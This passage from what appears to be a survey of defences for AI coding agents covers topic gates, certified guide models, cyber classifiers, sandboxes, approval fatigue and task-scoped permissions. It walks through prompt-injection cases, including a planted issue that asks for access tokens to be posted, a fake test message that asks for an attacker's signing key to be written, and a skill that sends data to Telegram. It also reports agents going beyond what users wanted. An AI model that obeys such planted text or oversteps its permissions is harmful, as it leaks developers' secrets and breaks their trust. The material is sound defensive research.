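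The new gate was better at separating topics within one collection of news articles. With the smaller model, an unwanted article scored higher than a wanted one 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the topic, compared with 73% to 82% for the older method. Some of its mistakes were debatable. For example, a gate trained on business news accepted a technology article about Intel's profits, which most people would also call business news.

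The gate did badly on a dataset with 150 narrow kinds of request, from banking queries to mechanical instructions. To catch 95% of the unwanted requests there, it would have had to reject 83% of the wanted ones with the smaller model and 48% with the larger. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features that are too coarse to separate such similar requests. Neither they nor Yunis and colleagues tested the range of work a coding agent does, but a gate that can't separate narrow intents would probably do poorly at allowing bug fixes while blocking new features.

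### A mathematical limit on off-topic answers

The evidence for all these methods comes from tests, so an attack that nobody tested may still get through. Emde and colleagues instead prove a limit that holds for every possible prompt, an approach they call domain certification. Their algorithm, VALID, combines a capable general model `L` with a much smaller guide model `G`, which the deployer trains from scratch on text from the permitted domain:

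1. `L` generates a response `y` to the prompt `x`.
2. The algorithm calculates `L(y|x)`, the probability that `L` gives that response to the prompt, and `G(y)`, the probability that `G` gives the same text without the prompt.
3. The user receives the response if `log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN`, where `N` is the length of the response in tokens (words or pieces of words) and `k` is a threshold set by the deployer.
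4. Otherwise `L` tries again, up to `T` times in total. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer.

The combined system `M` then satisfies this bound for every prompt `x`:

`M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)`

The bound follows from the third step, which releases a response only if `L(y|x)` is at most `2^(kN) · G(y)`. The chance of returning that response is therefore at most `2^(kN) · G(y)` on any one attempt, and at most `T` times that over `T` attempts. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so rewording the prompt can't raise it.

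Suppose `k` is 5, `T` is 1 and an off-topic response is 40 tokens long. If `G` gives those tokens a typical probability of 1/64, each one multiplies the bound by 32/64, or one half. The probability that the system produces that exact response is then less than one in a trillion. If the response is on topic and `G` gives its tokens a typical probability of 1/16, the bound is above 1 and doesn't restrict the response.

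The bound holds for any guide model, but it is only useful if `G` gives off-topic text a very low probability. It also applies to one exact response at a time. Adding up the bounds for every wording of an off-topic answer is impractical, so Emde and colleagues report the worst case in a finite sample of off-topic texts. Since `G` never receives the prompt, it can't detect a response that is off topic only because of the question. For example, "Once a year" is a good answer when a user asks a tax bot how often to file a return, but it is off topic when the user asks how often to shower.

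Stricter limits also block more good answers. On medical questions, limiting the chance of each sampled off-topic response to 1 in 100,000 meant rejecting about 15% of on-topic responses. The system's score on a medical benchmark, which counted rejected answers as wrong, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. A limit of 1 in 10 billion reduced it to 47.7%. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of around 1 in a billion for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year.

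Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions, but not on code. A guide for a coding agent would have to give ordinary code a high probability, and a script that deletes backups uses much the same commands as one that deletes temporary files. They acknowledge that a small guide probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A certificate for a coding agent might therefore rule out poetry but do little to prevent harmful programs.

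### Restrictions within coding

AI companies also restrict some coding requests, particularly those that could help with cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity.

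Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a post on a personal technical blog, that when a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to the less capable GPT-5.2 and notifies the user. After repeated flags, the system can reroute everything the account sends. Users who do legitimate security work can apply for wider access through an OpenAI programme now called Daybreak Access. With the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI may delay a flagged request for extra checks and offer to retry it with a faster, less capable model.

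Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and many flagged requests fall back to one of its Opus models. Blocks by these classifiers are separate from the model's own refusals, and Anthropic tells developers which classifier caused a block. Approved organisations can get access for security work through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

Users don't always know when a restriction applies. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately weakened some answers about building advanced AI systems without telling the user (Fortune, 2026). After researchers complained, Anthropic said it would make these restrictions visible too, Fortune (2026) reported in a follow-up. A developer who doesn't know about such a restriction may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work, and an explanation of the resulting code would not mention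 that the answer had been weakened.

It is unclear how often these systems flag harmless requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicted that the measures would affect a very small portion of traffic, while Vaughan points to dozens of complaints from developers whose legitimate work was flagged. The complaints show that mistakes happen, but not how often. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus, according to the press report *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). That figure also covers restrictions on biology and chemistry, and it doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones.

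Some mistakes are inevitable because attack requests look so much like ordinary work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattack requests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They note that harmful requests closely resemble defensive security work and, to a lesser extent, general coding.

Long prompts make harmful content harder to detect, which matters for coding agents because their prompts grow with every tool call. A probe that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage in a long file. One solution is to use the highest-scoring positions instead of the average.

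The team got the lowest error rate by using a probe for the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to a language model, though the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. But the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### When a harmful request is also a coding request

The main objection to limiting a coding agent to coding requests is that almost any goal can be phrased as one. Someone can ask for a program that prints an essay on Napoleon, calculates a drug dose or deletes a company's backups.

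Lei and colleagues tested a related problem by rewriting their off-topic questions to look like part of each agent's job while asking for the same information.

| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 4.2% |

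The disguise made little difference to the top two models, so better models can resist at least some disguises. Reminding Llama-3.3 of its instructions after each question raised its refusal rate on disguised questions to 85.4%. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of the questions it was supposed to answer, up from 3%. One successful disguised question can also make later ones more likely to succeed. In the role of a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 68.9% of disguised questions, but only 2.8% after it had answered one.

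However, better detection can't fully answer the objection. A good enough model could recognise an exam question disguised as a banking query. But a request for a script that deletes backups is a coding request, so a check for off-topic requests wouldn't catch it, however accurate the check was.

Supporters reply that scoping is only one layer of protection. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest using their gate with policy filters and human review, and OpenAI's cyber restrictions combine refusal training, monitoring and controlled access. Limits in the operating system can also stop an agent from deleting backups, however someone words the request.

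Limiting the model to coding requests stops most casual off-topic use, so it is a good way to save money or keep a product within regulations. It protects much less against damage, because once a harmful request involves code, the other safeguards must provide nearly all the protection. It also does little against prompt injection. A gate that checks only the developer's request misses hostile text in an issue or error message. Even if the gate checked everything, an instruction to print the machine's access tokens would pass as a coding request, because it is an ordinary shell command.

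The upload patch would pass all of these checks. The methods that screen requests would not block a request for a retry, because it is a coding request. VALID also checks the response, but a guide model trained on code would probably assign a high probability to a line that logs the details of a failed call.

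## Limiting the files, network and privileges an agent can use

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. If the user can delete a folder or read a password file, so can any command the agent runs. A sandbox removes some of these permissions from every command, whatever the user requested.

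Fixed limits don't depend on the model's judgement. Training, system prompts and classifiers only make harmful actions less likely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that such defences will always miss something, whereas a secret that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whoever or whatever is at fault. Fixed limits also work when nothing in the conversation looks suspicious. If an attacker tricks a developer into pasting in a hostile instruction, a classifier that checks whether the agent is doing what the user asked won't flag the agent for following it, but the agent still can't open a blocked connection.

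In a consensus report with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. But a sandbox applies its limits regardless of a command's purpose, so it permits a harmful edit to a writable file and blocks a harmless download from a host that isn't on its allowlist.

### How an operating system confines a command

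A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can refuse. A sandbox gives the kernel stricter rules for a particular command before the command starts. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, describe a strict version for Linux that they built to test coding agents:

1. **Network.** A firewall rule rejects all the agent's traffic except what goes through a proxy, a program on the same machine that passes connections on. The proxy compares each requested host with a list of 205 permitted domains and returns an error for any other. It runs under an administrator account, so the agent can't change it or switch it off.
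2. **Files.** The sandbox makes the system folders and most of the home folder read-only. The project folder, some temporary folders and the harness's own folders stay writable. The agent can still read files everywhere that an ordinary user can.
3. **Privileges.** The agent runs as an ordinary user who can't become an administrator. A kernel setting called `no_new_privs` also prevents any program the agent starts from gaining extra privileges.
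4. **Inheritance.** Every process that the command starts gets the same limits, as does every process started by those processes.

One command often starts many others, and these inherit this sandbox's limits. An agent therefore can't get around the limits by writing a script and running it. For example, a script to delete last year's backups fails if the sandbox makes their folder read-only.

The code editor Cursor sandboxes its agents on macOS with Seatbelt, which applies one set of rules to a command and everything it starts (Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). Cursor's developers rejected virtual machines on macOS because the machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

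Network and file limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secret file it can read. Without file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

The invented issue from earlier tells an agent to print the machine's access tokens and post them in a public comment. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, so printing the tokens would probably succeed. Posting them requires a connection to GitHub, which the proxy refuses unless the developer has allowed that host. A developer whose agent works on GitHub issues may well have allowed it. The proxy normally filters by host name and doesn't read encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish fetching an issue from posting a secret. To close this gap, the developer can list the credentials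 that sandboxed commands must not be able to access.

Sandboxes can also have flaws. Anthropic found the established isolation tools in its products dependable, but its own newer proxy was less dependable. Network limits have also failed elsewhere, including at OpenAI in September 2026.

A sandbox would not block the upload patch. If the agent tests its new function with the network off, `send` can't reach the server, so all four attempts fail and the function writes the token to `upload.log` each time. The sandbox allows these writes because the log is in the project folder, which the agent needs to edit to do its job.

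Claude Code has an optional setting that gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real credential. The proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved hosts. With this setting, the test would leave four placeholders in the log. But the faulty line would still be in the patch and would log real tokens once someone ran the code outside the sandbox.

### What two agents allow by default

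Claude Code and Codex have different default protections. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August 14, with a classifier reviewing actions instead of the user. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox is off by default. As of June 2026, Codex's sandbox was on by default on a developer's own machine, and the user approved exceptions to it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

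| Action | Claude Code in auto mode, sandbox off | Codex with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files in the project | Allowed | Allowed |
| Edit files elsewhere | Classifier decides | User decides |
| Run a shell command | Classifier decides in most cases | Allowed inside the sandbox |
| Use the network from a command | Classifier decides | User decides |

These settings are for projects under version control, where a developer can undo bad edits. For other folders, Codex recommends a read-only mode. Codex users can also send approval requests to a second AI agent, which denies those it rates as critical risks.

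When the classifier in Claude Code approves a command and the sandbox is off, the command runs with all the user's permissions. The sandbox limits writing to the project and temporary folders and blocks each network host until it is approved. However, it covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. To isolate the built-in tools as well, a developer has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

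Other editors start with fixed limits. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, now sandboxes the agent's terminal by default, blocking network requests and writes outside the project. Cursor lets commands run in its sandbox without approval and asks the user when one needs access beyond it, most often to the internet.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

The older way to control an agent is to ask the user before each risky action, but people get used to clicking "yes". Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier figures, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. These high approval rates alone don't show that users had stopped reading the prompts, because most requests are harmless.

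An experiment Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. Paid professional testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

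The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may explain part of the low overall rate. The decline is harder to explain that way, but it comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published these results to justify changing its default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

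Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. A sandbox reduces prompts because the harness can let a command run freely within fixed limits. Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts with its sandbox, and Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often. The companies measured different things in different products, and neither figure shows whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

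Having a classifier approve actions instead of the user avoids fatigue, but the classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast check that flags suspicious actions and a slower one that reasons about the flagged actions. Together they blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but they let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

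The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. The company says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

A classifier and a sandbox can each block harmful actions that the other allows. The classifier may stop an agent from deleting the user's unsaved work in a writable folder, where a sandbox would permit the deletion. If the classifier wrongly approves an upload to an unknown host, the sandbox can still block the connection.

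### Restrictions that last for the whole session

Most sandboxes let an agent ask for exceptions. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, the user or the classifier decides, or an existing rule approves the request. Users can turn these retries off, and organisations can do so for all their developers.

Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope* describes a stricter arrangement for Cortex Code, the coding agent in Snowflake's data platform. A user can make a chat read-only or limit it to one role, a named set of permissions such as a financial analyst's. Administrators can impose such limits on every chat, and users can tighten them but not loosen them. A restriction lasts until the chat ends, so anyone who needs more access has to start a new chat. When a restriction blocks an action, the agent explains why and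 may offer to write the database query for the user instead.

Locking the agent's role at the start of a session removes the mid-session decision that tired users get wrong, and it puts the restriction in place before the agent reads any hostile text. But someone has to predict what the task will need, which some researchers want software to do. If the role is too narrow, the user has to start again, and if it is too broad, the lock does little good. Where no administrator policy applies, a frustrated user can also open an unrestricted chat.

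### An agent that only returns a patch

The strictest design never executes anything for the agent. The agent reads a copy of the project and returns a diff as text. Ordinary software can check that the diff applies cleanly and changes only permitted files before a person decides whether to use it. Codex can come close to this design in read-only mode with approval requests turned off, where it can read files and answer questions but can't change anything. OpenAI also recommends working with patches instead of having Codex edit a project's tracked files directly.

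Such an agent could not delete backups, install a malicious package or tamper with the log of its own session. The attack that uses an issue to request access tokens would also fail, because the agent would have no shell to print them with and no way to post a comment. But a hostile instruction could still cause the model to put a harmful line in the patch, or to copy in a secret from a file it had read. Only the patch's reviewer could prevent that damage.

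The main drawback of preventing execution is that the agent can't test its work. It can't reproduce a bug, read a compiler error or find out that a fix has broken something else. Some faults are hard to find without running the code, as the Linux utilities experiment showed with `make`. People would have to run the tests and send the failures to the agent. One small advantage is that readers would know that any claim by the agent to have run the tests was false.

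The newsletter post *Help! My coding agent can run code* argues that useful agents need to run code. It rejects the alternative of giving an agent many narrow tools, each safe on its own, for two reasons. Agents seem to work better with a few general tools than with many specialized ones, presumably because their training data contains far more code than examples of choosing between tools. A coding agent is also more useful when it can do whatever the user thinks of, including things its developers never planned for. The post bases these points on experience and gives no measurements.

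Once an agent can run code in a general-purpose language, there is little distinction between safe and dangerous tools. The post gives the example of R, a statistics language that can run any shell command. Approving commands by their first few words is also unreliable, because `git push` is usually safe while `git push --force` can destroy other people's work. The post therefore recommends running everything in a sandbox and asking a second model about whatever the sandbox blocks.

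This is a good argument for letting agents run code, but it doesn't show that the code has to run with the developer's permissions. A patch-only agent could send each patch to a separate test server and get the results back, which would restore most of the feedback it needs. But the server would be running whatever the agent wrote, so it would need its own limits on files and network access. In practice, most teams need to decide where the agent's code should run and what it should be able to reach there.

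### What strict limits cost

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much strict limits interfere with an agent's work. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, comes from the company Accomplish AI, which also funded the experiments. They tested 12 pairs of model and harness on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, running each task three times under each of three policies. The most permissive policy gave the agent administrator rights and an open network connection. The middle one removed the administrator rights, and the strictest added the network and file limits described above and further limits on privileges.

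Under the strictest policy, every pair's task success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%.

| Model and harness | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Grok 4.5 kept most of its success, but at a higher cost, which rose from about $46 to $123 for one pass through the tasks. An organisation that chose a model by its score without restrictions might therefore get a different balance of success and cost from the one it expected. With only three attempts at each task, small differences between pairs may be due to chance.

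Some of the failures were unavoidable because the strictest policy made seven tasks impossible by design. Six of these had instructions that required changing a protected folder. For each of the other 82 tasks, the researchers found at least one solution that worked under the policy. The benchmark's own solution worked for 50 of them, and the researchers had to write a new one for the other 32.

On the 82 solvable tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1% under the restrictions. Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of those 7.4 points, and all the other restrictions together accounted for 1.8. The agents rarely gave up early. Most of the extra failures were runs that timed out or ended with a wrong solution. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks and found that nearly all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building programming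 tools from source because the agent couldn't install them normally.

The losses were also concentrated in the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Success on the other 50 barely changed. An organisation that has solutions to its typical tasks could therefore run those solutions under a proposed policy to find out where agents are likely to struggle.

The headline losses are slightly too high because some of the benchmark's automatic checks rejected valid work. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite in the project folder, but the original check didn't look there. Correcting the check raised the task's success rate under the strictest policy from 0% to 80.6%. The baseline permissions are also unusually generous, and some tasks, such as setting up a mail server, are closer to system administration than to programming. The benchmark measures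 only how much the limits reduce agents' success, so it can't show whether the protection justifies the loss.

Better harnesses might help agents work within these restrictions. In Boundary-Bench, agents learned about each restriction only by hitting an ordinary system error. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked attempts. Cursor's developers saw a similar problem in their tests, where agents kept retrying the same blocked command. Haugland reports that agents recovered far better once the harness showed them which limit had caused the failure.

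## Deriving an agent's permissions from its task

A sandbox normally applies the same limits whether an agent is fixing a typo or publishing a release. Fixing a typo requires write access to one file, while publishing requires network access and a credential. If a team sets the limits to allow publishing, an agent fixing a typo also has network access and a credential, which only an attacker would use during that task. Limits set for fixing typos would prevent the agent from publishing anything.

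*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about an email assistant. The assistant needs permission to send mail when the user asks it to email Alice an update. It doesn't need that permission to summarize unread messages, and if it has the permission anyway, a hostile message could trick it into forwarding the inbox to a stranger.

The problem also affects skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a real skill that records work sessions and draws a graph of them. It also instructed the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history to send out. Whether an upload is acceptable depends on the task. A skill that analyses a repository should upload its report if the user asked for that, but not if the user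 wanted a local summary.

Wu and colleagues therefore count an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorise it, or if the agent could complete the task without it. Their tool reruns a skill without the suspect action, and it flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or just under 10%. The tool did well on 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand. But half of those were excessive, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of the public skills it flagged.

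### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", a principle known as least privilege. Most organisations assign permissions by role instead, because changing an employee's access for every task takes too much work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents don't have this problem because their tasks arrive as text that software can read.

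In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records, which the user had no permission to change. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own permissions on a target that someone else chose.

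A coding agent can be confused in the same way. The harness runs with the developer's permissions, and the model's output determines which files and commands it uses them on. Prompt injection lets a stranger influence that output through text the model reads.

### How CapScope sets and checks permissions

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, September 2026) presents CapScope, a defence that adds permission checks to the harness of Pi, an open-source coding agent. The design assumes that the model may follow a planted instruction, so instead of trying to recognise hostile text, CapScope blocks the resulting tool call if the agent lacks permission for it.

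Each permission is a capability, written `Cap[e, φ]`. Here `e` is a type of effect, which can be Read, Write or Exec (running a shell command), and `φ` is a condition on the arguments of the tool call. A capability covers a call if the call has effect `e` and its arguments satisfy `φ`. For a repair that needs to edit source code, run tests and check types, the capabilities might be:

```
Cap[Read,  path is inside project/]
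Cap[Write, path is inside src/]
Cap[Exec,  command begins with "pytest" or "mypy src/"]
```

The harness resolves each path before checking it, so `src/../secrets.txt` doesn't count as inside `src/`. It also splits compound commands and checks every part, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't cover `pytest && curl`, which would run the tests and then contact a server.

Three rules determine what an agent can do with these capabilities. The first rule, Mint, creates the capabilities. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts what the whole task will need. Ordinary code then validates the prediction and turns it into a ceiling on the agent's permissions for the task.

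Derive applies when one agent delegates work to another. In CapScope's tests, an agent called the orchestrator plans the repair and hands subtasks to sub-agents. It requests capabilities for each sub-agent, and the harness installs only those that fit under the ceiling:

```
installed = { c' in requested | some c in ceiling has the same
              effect type and allows everything c' allows }
```

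For example, the orchestrator can narrow write access from `src/` to `src/parser.py`, but it can't widen access from one file to the whole folder. It can pass on write access from the ceiling even if it has no write access of its own.

Invoke applies to every tool call. The harness searches the capabilities of the agent that made the call and runs the call only if one of them covers it. Otherwise, the model receives a refusal.

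CapScope fixes the ceiling before the agent reads the repository because anyone who contributes to a project can plant text in it. If the model made its prediction later, a hostile README could lead it to include the attacker's action. With the ceiling already set, the README can still influence what the agents request, but it can't add to what the task allows. A developer can approve an extra capability later, which counts as a new Mint. An attacker who can add a file can also name it, so file names remain a possible route of attack, which Bouras and colleagues didn't test.

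### A planted instruction in the test output

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the rules with an example in which a developer asks an agent to fix failing tests in a login module. The orchestrator sends one sub-agent, the runner, to run the tests, and another, the patcher, to edit the source. The runner may read the test folder and run `pytest`, but has no Write capability. The patcher can write inside `src/`.

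An attacker has altered a test file so that the test suite prints a fake build system message. According to the message, the project's signing key has changed, and the fix is to write a new value into `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker supplied that value and could use it to forge login tokens.

1. The runner reads the test file, which its Read capability covers.
2. It runs `pytest`, which its Exec capability covers, and the note enters its prompt with the rest of the output.
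3. The runner believes the note and asks the harness to write the new key. The harness finds no Write capability and refuses.
4. The patcher, which has not seen the test output, fixes the bug.

A list of forbidden actions would have allowed the write, because `keys.py` is an ordinary source file. A policy written for this task but shared by all the agents would also have allowed it, because the repair requires write access to `src/`. CapScope blocks the write because the sub-agent that reads the note isn't the one that can edit the source.

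This protection has a gap because the runner can still report the suggested key change to the orchestrator, which might then ask the patcher to make it. The patcher's capability would allow the edit.

### What CapScope prevented and what it cost

Bouras and colleagues measured the effect using five small Python projects, each with one bug, such as an off-by-one error in a date range. They planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, the `AGENTS.md` file, a skill, a source comment or the test output. The instruction asked for something plausible but unnecessary, such as running one of the project's utilities. If an agent complied, the action left a marker on disk that the researchers could detect.

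The experiment covered every combination of project and place three times under each of four permission schemes, for 300 runs in total. All runs used the model qwen3.5-flash, with an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
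| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference, because it covered familiar dangers such as `sudo` and files containing secrets, which the planted instructions avoided. Fitting the policy to the task helped somewhat. CapScope, which also gave each agent its own permissions, helped the most, though the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs under it.

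All three successful attacks on CapScope came through `AGENTS.md`, which the orchestrator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still succeed, provided the action fits under the ceiling. A sub-agent may receive broader access than its subtask needs, such as a whole folder instead of one file. Injected text may also change how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the sub-agent receives the capability the attacker wants.

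CapScope more than doubled the mean time per run. Five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the mean, and the median was 208 seconds. Agents caused part of the delay by repeating attack-related calls after they were refused. A developer watching the session could have stopped them, but no human took part in the tests.

Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the initial prediction left out write access that the patcher needed. In two more, the runner worked out the right edit, but the orchestrator never passed it to an agent that could make it. The other three had passing tests but ran out of time.

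These were tiny repairs, and it is much harder to predict which files a dependency upgrade or a large redesign will touch. The attack rates without CapScope would also probably be lower with a stronger model. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model with no added defence resisted every attack selected from an established benchmark, but 17.5% of newly generated attacks succeeded, so better models haven't removed the need for a defence.

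CapScope also doesn't keep data confidential. An agent that may read one file and write another can copy text from the first to the second. Every agent can also run search commands such as `grep`, which can read files outside the agent's Read capability. A permitted test command can run hostile code from the project, so CapScope still needs a sandbox.

### Errors in predicting what a task needs

The model that predicts the permissions can get them wrong, as it did for the two repairs that lacked write access. Noyan's evaluation, also from September 2026, measures such errors on office tasks rather than programming. It uses 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the fewest permissions it needs from a list of 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

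Each permission has a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk, and the weights add up to 31. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of this total on average. Adding the model's prediction for each task raised the average reduction to 84.4%.

That is a large gain, but the measure also counts permissions removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The combined system withheld a permission the task needed in 23 of the 100 test requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, did so in only 11% of requests, but it granted an unnecessary permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings.

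Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks missing a permission, and an average precision of at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. All the requests were legitimate, so the results don't show how the model would handle a task description that an attacker had influenced.

Some errors came from permissions that were too coarse. `database_read`, which covered both harmless and sensitive data, accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants at the recommended settings. Permission for a coding agent to run any shell command would have the same fault on a larger scale. CapScope's conditions on commands are finer, but they also require the model to predict more details.

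Noyan also tried fixed rules against risky combinations of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests. If the prediction step failed completely, these rules would reduce the remaining risk in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%. They would also block 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks, often because a rule removed a permission the task needed, even though the task would never have used the other permission in the combination.

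### Withdrawing permissions when a subtask ends

Even a correct prediction of an agent's permissions covers the whole task, while the agent may need a particular file for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws a permission once the subtask that justified it is finished.

PORTICO works from a contract written for each task. The contract lists the agent's initial permissions, the extra ones it may request, the events that end them, and actions that are always forbidden. In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`:

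1. The agent starts with access to the API file and its test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses because the contract never allows that.
3. It requests access to the serialization file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO issues temporary handles, which are references that the agent must use to read or write the file.
4. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
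5. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the options it shows the model.
6. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses. Access can resume only after a new trusted event, such as a person's approval.

PORTICO acts on evidence from outside the model's text, such as the result of a test that PORTICO launched, so the model can't extend its access by claiming that it still has work to do or close a grant by announcing success. After a grant closes, the model may retain the file's name and contents, but it can't open the file again without a new grant.

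Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs and made identical decisions until the subtask closed. Afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to read the file again, while the other version allowed them. In six live tests with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, every attempt to reuse old permissions for file writes, git changes and network requests failed under PORTICO and succeeded under the version without withdrawal.

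These results confirm that the mechanism works, but a system that never cancels permissions was bound to accept old ones. The results don't show how often an agent doing ordinary work would misuse an old permission. Santos-Grueiro describes the live tests as targeted checks, not estimates of how often attacks succeed.

The drop in task success is easier to interpret. On 37 small coding tasks, each run five times, agents under PORTICO succeeded in 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist. When agents couldn't request anything beyond their initial permissions, the success rate fell to 21%. In further tests on real repositories, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while a version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it.

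PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in its main tests. However, the same contract set the limits and defined what counted as a violation, so this result is weak evidence that the contracts were right. Someone also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. CapScope avoids this work by having a model predict the permissions, but the model may make the kinds of errors that Noyan measured.

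### Two earlier designs, CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, controls where data can go as well as which actions an agent can take. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planner turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted text. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

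Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The planner writes three steps: read the messages, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. A hostile message in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the planner never reads it. But the hostile message could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

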